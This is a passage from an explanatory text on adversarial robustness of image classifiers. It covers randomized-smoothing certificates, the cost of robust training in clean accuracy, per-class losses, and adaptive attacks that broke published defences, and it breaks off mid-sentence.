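Noise training alone gives no protection against a strong attack. A developer who also adds noise when classifying, however, can prove that small changes will not alter the answer. The method, randomized smoothing, works with any trained network *f*. For each input *x*, the developer makes many copies with fresh Gaussian noise, runs the network on every copy, and returns the most common class. With an unlimited number of copies, this defines a new classifier *g*, the smoothed classifier:

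*g*(*x*) = the class *c* with the highest P<sub>ξ</sub>[ *f*(*x* + ξ) = *c* ]

Here ξ is the noise, which has standard deviation σ in every brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such a classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest guarantee that can be proved from the votes alone.

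### The certified radius

Let *p<sub>A</sub>* be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy of *x* to the most common class, *A*, and *p<sub>B</sub>* the probability for the runner-up. The theorem says that *g*(*x* + δ) is still *A* for every change δ smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) [ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>B</sub>*) ]

*R* is the certified radius. The size of a change is the same distance as in the earlier formula for errors in noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the same bell-curve function. The theorem still holds if the developer puts in a value of *p<sub>A</sub>* that is too low and a value of *p<sub>B</sub>* that is too high. Since *p<sub>B</sub>* can't exceed 1 − *p<sub>A</sub>*, he can use the simpler formula

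*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*)

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies at least 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as a stop sign. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.9) is 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one brightness value by 163/255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph by about 3/255 each, without altering the majority classification. If the network classified 99% of the copies as a stop sign, the radius would be 1.16, and at 60% it would be 0.13.

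The proof works because an attack moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. A typical copy in this example is 27.7 away from the photograph, so after a move of 0.64 the old and new clouds still overlap, which limits how many votes can change. To find the exact limit, Cohen and colleagues worked out which network, of all those that give 90% of the original copies the label "stop sign", would give that label to the fewest moved copies. In this worst case, all the other answers lie beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, where the move raises the probability most. The share of "stop sign" votes then falls to

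Φ( Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p<sub>A</sub>*) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. A move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class can win. The argument covers every possible network, so the developer doesn't need to analyse the weights, and the method works on networks far too large for branch and bound.

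A linear classifier has a flat boundary, and the formula is the one Ford and colleagues used to relate errors on noisy inputs to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. For a nonlinear network, the formula gives a distance within which the smoothed classifier's answer provably stays the same.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because for any larger change some network with the same shares would give a different answer. A particular smoothed classifier may be much more stable than its certified radius indicates. For example, if the input is a single number, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the network errs only between −0.61 and 0.61, then the network is right on 54% of noisy copies of zero, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. But moving the input away from zero in either direction makes errors rarer, so the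 majority answer never changes.

### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute *p<sub>A</sub>* exactly for a neural network, so the developer estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the network on 100 noisy copies to pick the likely top class. They then draw 100,000 new copies and count how many get that class. They don't reuse the first 100 because those were used to choose the class and would tend to overstate its share. From the count, a standard binomial calculation gives a lower limit for *p<sub>A</sub>*, with a probability of at most 0.001 that the limit is too high. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

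If the classifier labels 90,000 of the 100,000 copies "stop sign", the lower limit is 89.7% and the radius is 0.63 instead of 0.64. The error probability applies to each image separately, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all *n* copies get the same class, the true share may be slightly below 100%. With an error probability of α, the lower limit is α<sup>1/*n*</sup>, since a network with exactly that share would produce *n* identical votes with probability α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001,

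*R* ≤ 0.5 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.001<sup>1/100,000</sup>) = 0.5 × Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99993) = 0.5 × 3.81 = 1.91

A million copies would raise the ceiling only to 2.17, and doubling the ceiling would take about 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> copies. The practical way to certify larger changes is to use more noise, because the ceiling is proportional to σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, so the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 took about 42 hours. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet photograph in 0.15 seconds, but their procedure abstained on 12% of the photographs because the leading class might have been ahead by chance. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1% and took 15 seconds per photograph. An attacker can cause abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius.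 Such a change can bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier abstains most of the time, although its true majority has not changed.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least *r*. Unlike measured robust accuracy, it is, apart from a small sampling error, a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's accuracy under any attack within that radius, known or unknown.

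The network must recognise very noisy images to certify a useful radius, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise of the same σ. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers clean accuracy and certified accuracy at small radii. On ImageNet, σ = 0.5 gave 57% clean accuracy and 46% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but no certificates at 2.0, which is above the ceiling for that σ. With σ = 1, clean accuracy fell to 44% and certified accuracy at 0.5 to 38%, but 19% of the images had a certificate at 2.0. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, found that more noise steadily raises the bias, the part of the error that remains after averaging over networks trained on different samples. Larger perturbations have the same effect in adversarial training.

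Adversarial training can improve the network inside the smoothed classifier. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, ran PGD, and a related attack, on the vote itself. Their attack draws *m* noise patterns, averages the network's probabilities for the correct class, and looks for the change that maximises

−log [ (1/*m*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *p<sub>y</sub>*(*x* + δ + ξ<sub>*i*</sub>) ]

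An earlier attack averaged the losses instead of the probabilities and worked poorly. If the correct class has probability 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.001 on another, the average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80, but the average of the two losses is 3.5. Nearly all of the 3.5 comes from the second copy, even though that copy counts for only one vote.

At each training step, Salman and colleagues found such a change, added the same noise patterns to the altered image, and trained the network on the results. With ten attack steps and eight patterns, the largest settings they tried, the attack alone takes 80 forward and backward passes per image. Ordinary adversarial training of the network, without noise in the attack, produced noticeably lower certified accuracy. The certificates come from the same sampling test as before, so the radii are valid even if a weak attack during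 training leaves them small.

The table compares the two kinds of training, with clean accuracy in brackets. Each figure comes from the network that did best at that radius.

| Dataset and radius | Noise training | Adversarial training on the vote |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 45% (55%) |
| ImageNet, 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 28% (42%) |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (42%) |
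| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61% (77%) | 73% (85%) |

The ImageNet figures come from 500 test images, so each is uncertain by about four points either way. More data helped here too. Pre-training on ImageNet and using extra unlabelled photographs raised Salman and colleagues' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81% at a radius of 0.25, with 91% clean accuracy. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 63% and clean accuracy 81%, compared with 43% and 66% for noise training.

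Another approach removes the noise before the network classifies the image. The theorem holds for any *f*, including a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier never trained on noisy images. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser and reported 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

### How large a certified change is

Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one brightness value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of a step to each value if the change is spread evenly.

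Larger images don't increase the certified change per value, if the change is spread evenly. Cohen and colleagues point out that an image with twice the width and height stays recognisable under twice the noise, which doubles the radius. But it also has four times as many values, which cancels the gain.

Covering the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value requires a radius of 1.74. At 1.75, Salman and colleagues certified 24% of the test images with a network whose clean accuracy was 53%. The best robust accuracy measured under the 8/255 limit is about 75%. Part of this difference comes from the conversion, because a radius of 1.75 also covers changes that the per-value limit forbids, such as raising one pixel value from black to full brightness. At 2/255, which requires a radius of only 0.435, certified accuracy was 68.2% and clean accuracy was 86.2%.

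Gaussian noise suits this one measure of distance. Small rotations or a sticker on a sign can easily exceed a certified radius, because they change many brightness values or change a few by a large amount. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) studies attackers who alter the labels of training examples, and treats the theorem as one case of a more general guarantee, in which other kinds of noise can protect against other kinds of change.

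### What the certificate leaves open

The proof applies only to the vote. If a developer certifies a smoothed classifier but then runs the network just once on each image to save time, those answers have no guarantee.

The certified answer can also be wrong, because a proof that a prediction stays constant does not show that it is correct. Certified accuracy counts only correct answers, which testers can identify because they know the true labels. Those labels are unknown when the classifier is in use. A certificate for a new image shows only that, if the image was altered from an original within the radius, the original would have received the same answer.

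Outside the radius, an attacker may still find changes that a person would overlook. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, designed an attack that makes small changes to the main object and much larger ones to the background, where people pay less attention. They adapted it to smoothed classifiers by averaging the loss over random noise, and tested it on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in six classes, such as cats and clocks. Each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies. The column headings give the largest change to the object and to the background, measured in the same way as the radius:

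| Noise σ | No attack | 0.25 and 1.25 | 0.5 and 2.5 | 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 71.4% | 29.7% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 31.6% | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 47.7% | 28.2% | 14.4% | 1.5% |

These results don't contradict the theorem. The weakest of the three attacks can make a change of total size 1.27, while the maximum certified radius with σ = 0.25 is 0.95, even with 100,000 copies. With σ = 1 the maximum is 3.81, but a certificate would cover a change of 1.27 only where the network agrees on at least about 90% of the noisy copies. The strongest attack, at 5.1, exceeds the maximum radius for every noise level in the table.

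Abstentions account for only some of the lost accuracy. Tong and colleagues also tested a classifier with σ = 0.5 that used a single noisy copy and therefore never abstained. When they changed the object by up to 4/255 per pixel and the background by up to 20/255, its accuracy fell from 66.0% to 19.8%. A stronger attack might lower accuracy further, since theirs averaged the losses rather than the probabilities.

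## The cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on unaltered inputs, which are nearly all that most systems receive. Papers on new defences report this clean accuracy, but they seldom report what a comparable network achieves without the defence. Bunzel made that comparison for the 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard, and none matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary model.

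### Choosing an ordinary model for comparison

The size of the gap depends heavily on the comparison. Bunzel took the best and the median ordinary models from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results, and also looked for an ordinary network with the same architecture as each robust one. These are his average gaps, in percentage points:

| Benchmark and limit | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture | Exact matches only |
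|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The gap to the best model is the accuracy a developer gives up if he could otherwise have used that model. It reflects differences in architecture and pre-training as well as the effect of adversarial training. The median depends on which results the site lists. Its ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% because some of the models learned from only one or a few examples. Its CIFAR lists have only 20 to 22 entries each.

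Matching the architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but 94 of Bunzel's 184 matches use a related network because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. This seems to have caused an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its match. The match would therefore score 95.34%, which is the figure he gives for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary network of the same family, scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap about 5.6 points. The average of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The 13.96 points for exact matches is more reliable, though it comes from only ten models.

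Comparing a robust model with an ordinary network of the same architecture can still understate the loss of accuracy, because many robust models were trained on extra or generated images that were not used to train the ordinary network. In the PRBench tests on CIFAR-10, PGD training lowered a ResNet-18's clean accuracy by about 11 percentage points.

The gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model reaches 93.6%, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so the robust model misclassifies about 13 times as many ordinary photographs.

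### Data for which the conflict is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however many examples it trains on. Its example has two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. One strong feature equals *y* with probability *p* and −*y* otherwise, and each of many weak features equals a small multiple of *y* plus random noise.

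Suppose *p* is 95% and there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03*y* plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. But the noise in the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier has to use the weak features to get more than 95% clean accuracy.

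An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the average from 0.03*y* to −0.03*y*, which makes a classifier that relies on the average wrong 99.87% of the time. The same attacker can barely affect the strong feature, whose two values differ by 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

The theorem covers every classifier in between. If the clean error rate is at most δ, then

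robust accuracy ≤ δ · *p* / (1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 0.01 × 0.95/0.05, or 19%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 10,000 inputs, the strong feature is misleading on 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes 100 mistakes, so it gets at least 400 of those 500 right. It therefore follows the weak features at least 80% of the time when the strong one disagrees with them. Now the attacker reverses the weak features of every input. Each of the other 9,500 then looks exactly like an unaltered input from the opposite class whose strong feature is misleading, so the classifier gets at most 20% of them right, or 1,900. If all 100 of its clean mistakes were among the 500 misleading inputs, it gets those 500 wrong under attack, because all their evidence now points to the wrong class. Its accuracy under attack is then at most 19%, and it is lower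 if some of the 100 mistakes were on other inputs.

The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 57% at a clean accuracy of 97%, and 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which the strong feature achieves alone. In this example, raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers the limit by 76 points.

The proof shows that the conflict is unavoidable for data like this, even with more training examples. It doesn't show that the same is true of photographs, because the example assumes that small changes can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Whether that is true of real classes depends on the data.

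### Distances between real classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images from different classes. Suppose that any two such images differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel value. If an attacker can change each value by at most ε, no image they produce can be within ε of both. A simple classifier that gives each input the label of the closest stored image, judged by the largest difference in any pixel value, would then label all the stored images correctly under every permitted attack.

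Real datasets pass this test. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 of the pixel range, and a perturbation limit of 8/255 requires a difference of only 0.063. Yang and colleagues concluded that the conflict is not inherent in these datasets. They blamed training methods that produce networks that generalise poorly or whose outputs change too sharply near the data.

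Their argument shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the images they measured. It doesn't show how to find one that also works on new photographs, and comparing pixels with stored images is a poor way to recognise a cat in a new pose. Distances between sampled images also can't establish that such a classifier exists for all possible images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted about 7% of CIFAR-10's test images as having no recognisable true class after attacks within 8/255. A small part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness may therefore be unavoidable on this benchmark, but far less than in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

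### How limited data can cause the loss

Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that adversarial training can lower accuracy on ordinary inputs even when a perfect classifier exists and every training label is correct. They worked with linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted inputs.

Suppose, for example, that each input has three numbers and the correct output is *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>, so *x*<sub>1</sub> is irrelevant. Among the weights that fit its data, the learner chooses those with the smallest sum of squares. From one example, (0, 1, 0) with output 1, it learns the weights (0, 1, 0). If we add an altered copy, (1, 2, −1), whose correct output is still 1, it learns (−½, 1, ½) instead.

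The third weight has moved closer to its correct value of 1, but the learner now also uses *x*<sub>1</sub>. If *x*<sub>1</sub> varies much more than *x*<sub>3</sub> among ordinary inputs, that is a bad exchange. With independent inputs that average zero, a variance of 9 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and a variance of 1 for *x*<sub>3</sub>, the average squared error rises from 1 to

9 × (½)² + 1 × (½)² = 2.5

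Unlabelled ordinary inputs would have shown the learner how much *x*<sub>1</sub> varies. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels such inputs, and the final model trains on them together with the altered examples. Here, the weights that fit both examples and stay closest to the ordinary model's predictions are (−0.1, 1, 0.9), and the error falls to 0.1. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that robust self-training doesn't increase the clean error in noiseless linear regression, and found that on CIFAR-10 it improved both clean and robust accuracy over adversarial training alone.

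Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for the model Schmidt and colleagues analysed, in which each example is its class's centre plus noise. They derive that unlabelled examples can close the gap between ordinary and robust learning if their number is proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the number of input values.

Limited data seems to cause a good part of the accuracy loss on photographs, though the exact share is unknown. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose when developers began to train on millions of generated images, but they also moved to larger networks, which may explain some of the gain. Even the best adversarially trained networks still make many more mistakes on clean images than ordinarily trained ones.

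### Attempts to reduce the cost

The simplest control is the weight in TRADES, which lets a developer trade some robustness for higher accuracy on ordinary inputs. Several recent methods aim to improve one without reducing the other.

Adversarial training commonly minimises a weighted average of the clean loss and the loss on attacked images, but the gradients of these two losses can point in conflicting directions. If one is (1, 0) and the other is (−0.8, 0.6), a step down their equal average lowers each loss at only a tenth of the rate that a step down its own gradient would. With 80% of the weight on the attacked images, the step raises the clean loss. In *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the conflict grows with the size of the permitted change to the image, and replaced the fixed weight with one that takes the conflict into account. They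 report a better balance of clean and robust accuracy, both when training a network from scratch and when adjusting a small part of an existing one.

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, measured how far an attack moves a network's class scores. In an adversarially trained network, the scores moved less on images the attack caused the network to misclassify than on images it still classified correctly. Wang and Liu conclude that training pushed too hard to keep the scores constant on difficult images. A simpler possible explanation is that the misclassified images started close to the decision boundary and needed only a small movement to cross it.

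Their method, RPAT, asks the scores to change evenly between the clean image *x* and the attacked image *x*′. With *m* for the image halfway between them, it adds a penalty whenever the two halves of the change differ:

‖ (*z*(*m*) − *z*(*x*)) − (*z*(*x*′) − *z*(*m*)) ‖²

If the correct class leads by 6 on the clean image and by 2 on the attacked one, the penalty is smallest when the lead at the midpoint is 4. Unlike a penalty on all change, it is zero when the lead declines steadily from 6 to 2.

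The Robust Alignment method of Wang and colleagues uses a similar idea, but also treats images near the decision boundary differently. They selected images whose classification an attack could change with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit, and weakened the training attack on those. This improved the network's clean accuracy and hardly changed its robustness. Weakening the attack on the other images made the network much less robust.

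The dummy-class method, DUCAT, promises far more. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, argue that a network shouldn't have to put a photograph and its attacked version in the same class. They found that more than 80% of test images either withstood the attack under all four training methods they tried or failed under all four, and took this as a sign that the goal these methods share is too strict. DUCAT therefore gives each class a dummy partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs, such as "cat" and "dummy cat". Training moves attacked images of cats towards "dummy cat", and a separate step changes that answer back to "cat" when the network is in use.

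Yanyun Wang is the first author of the last three papers, which all start from the same results for a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| PGD with RPAT | 83.20% | 48.00% |
| Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| PGD with dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% |

RPAT and Robust Alignment give small gains. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 scores about 95%, so Robust Alignment recovers less than one of the twelve points lost to adversarial training, and RPAT recovers about a quarter of a point. The gains also vary, and adding RPAT to MART lowered clean accuracy from 77.93% to 75.44%. The main tests of both methods use PGD and AutoAttack, which were not designed for either. This is less worrying than it would be for a defence that changes how the classifier gives its answer, because both methods leave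 an ordinary network at the end of training. Such a network can still have hidden weaknesses. Logit squeezing also left an ordinary network, and PGD still overestimated its robustness.

### An attack fitted to dummy classes

The 58.61% figure for dummy classes has a serious flaw. AutoAttack stops once any other class scores higher than the true class. When "dummy cat" overtakes "cat", the attack stops, but the classifier then changes "dummy cat" back to "cat", so the final answer is still correct.

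Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker would know the weights but not which dummy belongs to which class. They tested attacks aimed at randomly chosen other classes, which were weaker than the usual untargeted attack. But an attacker who can run the network could work out the pairs by attacking a few photographs and seeing which classes the network assigns them to. A white-box attacker, in the usual sense of the term, would know the pairs from the start.

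Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, designed an attack that lowers the scores of both partners together. It counts as a success only when

max(*z*<sub>cat</sub>, *z*<sub>dummy cat</sub>) < the highest score of any other class

At each step, the attack gives more weight to whichever partner has the higher score. The share that goes to the real class is

*a* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*c*(*z*<sub>cat</sub> − *z*<sub>dummy cat</sub>)))

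With *c* = 2, close to the setting that worked best, the attack puts 98% of its weight on "cat" when the score for "cat" is higher by 2, and splits the weight equally when the two scores are the same. Without this smooth weighting, the attack could push one score down while the other rose.

With 100 steps, the new attack lowered the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 32.01%, and with 1,000 steps it lowered it to 29.52%. The PGD-trained network that this one was supposed to improve on scored 46.74%, so the new network gave up much of that robustness to gain accuracy on clean inputs. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 25.20% to 10.55%.

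### Mixing a robust and an ordinary network

Another approach keeps both kinds of network and averages their class probabilities:

*p*(*x*) = (1 − *w*) *p*<sub>ordinary</sub>(*x*) + *w* *p*<sub>robust</sub>(*x*)

Suppose *w*, the robust network's weight, is 0.6. On a clean photograph, the robust network may give the wrong class a probability of 0.5 and the right class 0.4, while the ordinary network gives the right class 0.99. The mixture gives the right class 0.64, so the ordinary network corrects the mistake.

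Under attack, the ordinary network can at worst give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still right if the robust network's lead for the correct class is greater than (1 − *w*)/*w*, which is 0.67 here. Probabilities of 0.8 for the correct class and 0.1 for the next most likely class are enough, but 0.6 and 0.3 are not. The mixture therefore works well only if the robust network is much more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

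MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts the robust network's scores to widen that difference, without further training. According to Bunzel, it has the smallest gap among the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the 8/255 limit, at 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. The leaderboard's AutoAttack isn't fitted to mixtures, but by the inequality, a fitted attack would have to reduce the robust network's lead to 0.67 or less. A mixture can therefore protect against unknown attacks on its ordinary network, as long as the robust network keeps a larger lead than that.

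### Uneven losses between classes

Average accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Han Xu and colleagues (2021) used PGD adversarial training on a ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10. The model correctly classified 93% of unaltered automobiles but only 65% of cats. When the images were altered by a PGD attack, it correctly classified 67% of automobiles and 17% of cats. The dataset has equal numbers of images in each class, and Xu and colleagues did not find such large differences with ordinary training.

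They explained this with a simple model in which each input is a single number and one class varies more than the other. Class A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while class B has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier picks a threshold and assigns anything above it to A. If both classes are equally common, the classifier makes the fewest mistakes on clean inputs with a threshold of 0.34, where it misclassifies 5% of A and 12% of B.

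Suppose an attacker can move each number by up to 1 towards the other class. The best threshold under attack is −0.24. With this threshold, the classifier misclassifies 1% of A and 19% of B on clean inputs. Robust training has improved accuracy on the easy class and reduced it on the hard one. This is because B is widely spread, so moving the threshold into B adds fewer errors there under attack than it removes from A.

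Developers need to check clean and robust accuracy for each class, because an acceptable average can include a large loss on one class. A sign classifier that loses five percentage points of accuracy overall might lose none on stop signs and thirty on some rarer sign.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable also depends on how often attacks happen. Wang, Liu and their co-authors rank methods partly by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, as do the other two papers by Yanyun Wang. That mean is the accuracy of a system in which half of all inputs are attacks. Bunzel deliberately keeps the two accuracies separate.

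Suppose a scanner checks a million e-mail attachments, 100 of which an attacker has altered to look harmless. If adversarial training raises the share of altered files it catches from zero to 50%, and the share of harmless files it flags from 1% to 3%, the scanner catches 50 more altered files but produces about 20,000 more false alarms, or 400 for each extra altered file caught. Of all its alarms on harmless and altered files, only about one in 600 is for an altered file.

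If an analyst needs five minutes to check each alarm, the extra false alarms add about 1,670 hours of work, or 33 hours for each additional attack caught. That could be worthwhile for a hospital or a power company, where one malicious file can stop work for days, but it would be a waste for a filter that only blocks advertising.

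## Testing against attackers who know the defence

The attack designed for the network with dummy classes found many harmful changes that AutoAttack had missed. A defence can therefore reach a high robust accuracy by removing harmful changes, or just by making them harder for a particular attack to find. Many published defences for image classifiers have mostly made the changes harder to find, often without their developers realising it.

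### Obfuscated gradients

PGD and similar attacks need a gradient that points towards a harmful change. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design deprives attacks of such a gradient.

Suppose a classifier takes a single number *x*, rounds it to the nearest whole number, and gives the correct class a score of 5 − round(*x*). Its answer is correct while the score is positive. An attacker starts at *x* = 3, where the score is 2, and may change *x* by up to 3. Changing *x* to 6 would lower the score to −1 and make the answer wrong. But a tiny change to *x* doesn't alter the rounded value, so the slope is zero, and an attack that follows the slope leaves *x* at 3 and makes the classifier look robust.

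An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily get past it. He computes the score with the real classifier, but when he computes the slope he pretends that rounding returns its input unchanged. The slope is then −1, and following it takes him to 6. In general, if a defence puts a step *g* with no useful slope in front of a network *f*, and *g*(*x*) is close to *x*, he uses

∇<sub>*x*</sub> *f*(*g*(*x*)) ≈ ∇<sub>*z*</sub> *f*(*z*) at *z* = *g*(*x*)

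If *g*(*x*) isn't close to *x*, the attacker substitutes the slope of a smooth function that resembles *g*. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. A defence can also make gradients useless by introducing random choices, or by chaining together so many computations that the gradients become tiny or enormous.

They tested nine methods from the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attackers but offered no proof. Seven had obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. These are the results for which the developers' own figures are available for comparison:

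| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Compressing, cropping or rebuilding the image | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

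Thermometer encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This blocks the gradient much as rounding does. In the developers' own tests, adversarial examples made on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while a direct attack on the defended network left it at 80%. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that one without them can, so the direct attack must have missed changes that would have lowered accuracy further.

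Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. One-step attacks may do better than many-step attacks, or random sampling may find harmful changes that a gradient attack missed. Accuracy may stay above zero when attackers can change the image without limit, even though they could replace it with a picture of something else.

The two methods that held up were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, as claimed. Plain adversarial training adds no rounding, randomness or other step that would block a gradient. The attacks succeeded on about half of the images, so the gradients were usable. Mądry's team had also checked for all the warning signs. The other method, a variant that trains partly on attacks computed against an earlier network, had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the usual perturbation limit.

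Adversarial training doesn't guarantee usable gradients, as the collapse of one-step training showed. It also protects mainly against the kind of input change used in training. Adding another defence to it can make the result worse. For example, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened.

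### Developers who attack their own defences

An attack designed with knowledge of a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Almost no papers on new defences included one in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10:

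| Defence | How it works | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Keeps only the largest values in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combines networks that each sort the classes into two groups | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Trains several networks to differ on the wrong classes | 48.4% | 0% |
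| Mixup inference | Blends the input with random images and averages the scores | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | Removes random pixels and reconstructs the image | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Trains a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The limit was about 8/255 per pixel, except for ensemble diversity, where it was only 0.01 of the pixel range.

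Tramèr's team broke the ensemble diversity defence using existing attack methods. The defence's developers had tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps lowered it further, to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%. The team then switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and works back towards the original. Repeating that attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

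The test of asymmetrical adversarial training had a less obvious fault. That defence predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score *h*, and its developers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. A change that adds 4 to every score raises the attack's objective from 2 to 6, but the correct class still leads by 3. Tramèr and colleagues aimed at each wrong class *t* in turn and maximised

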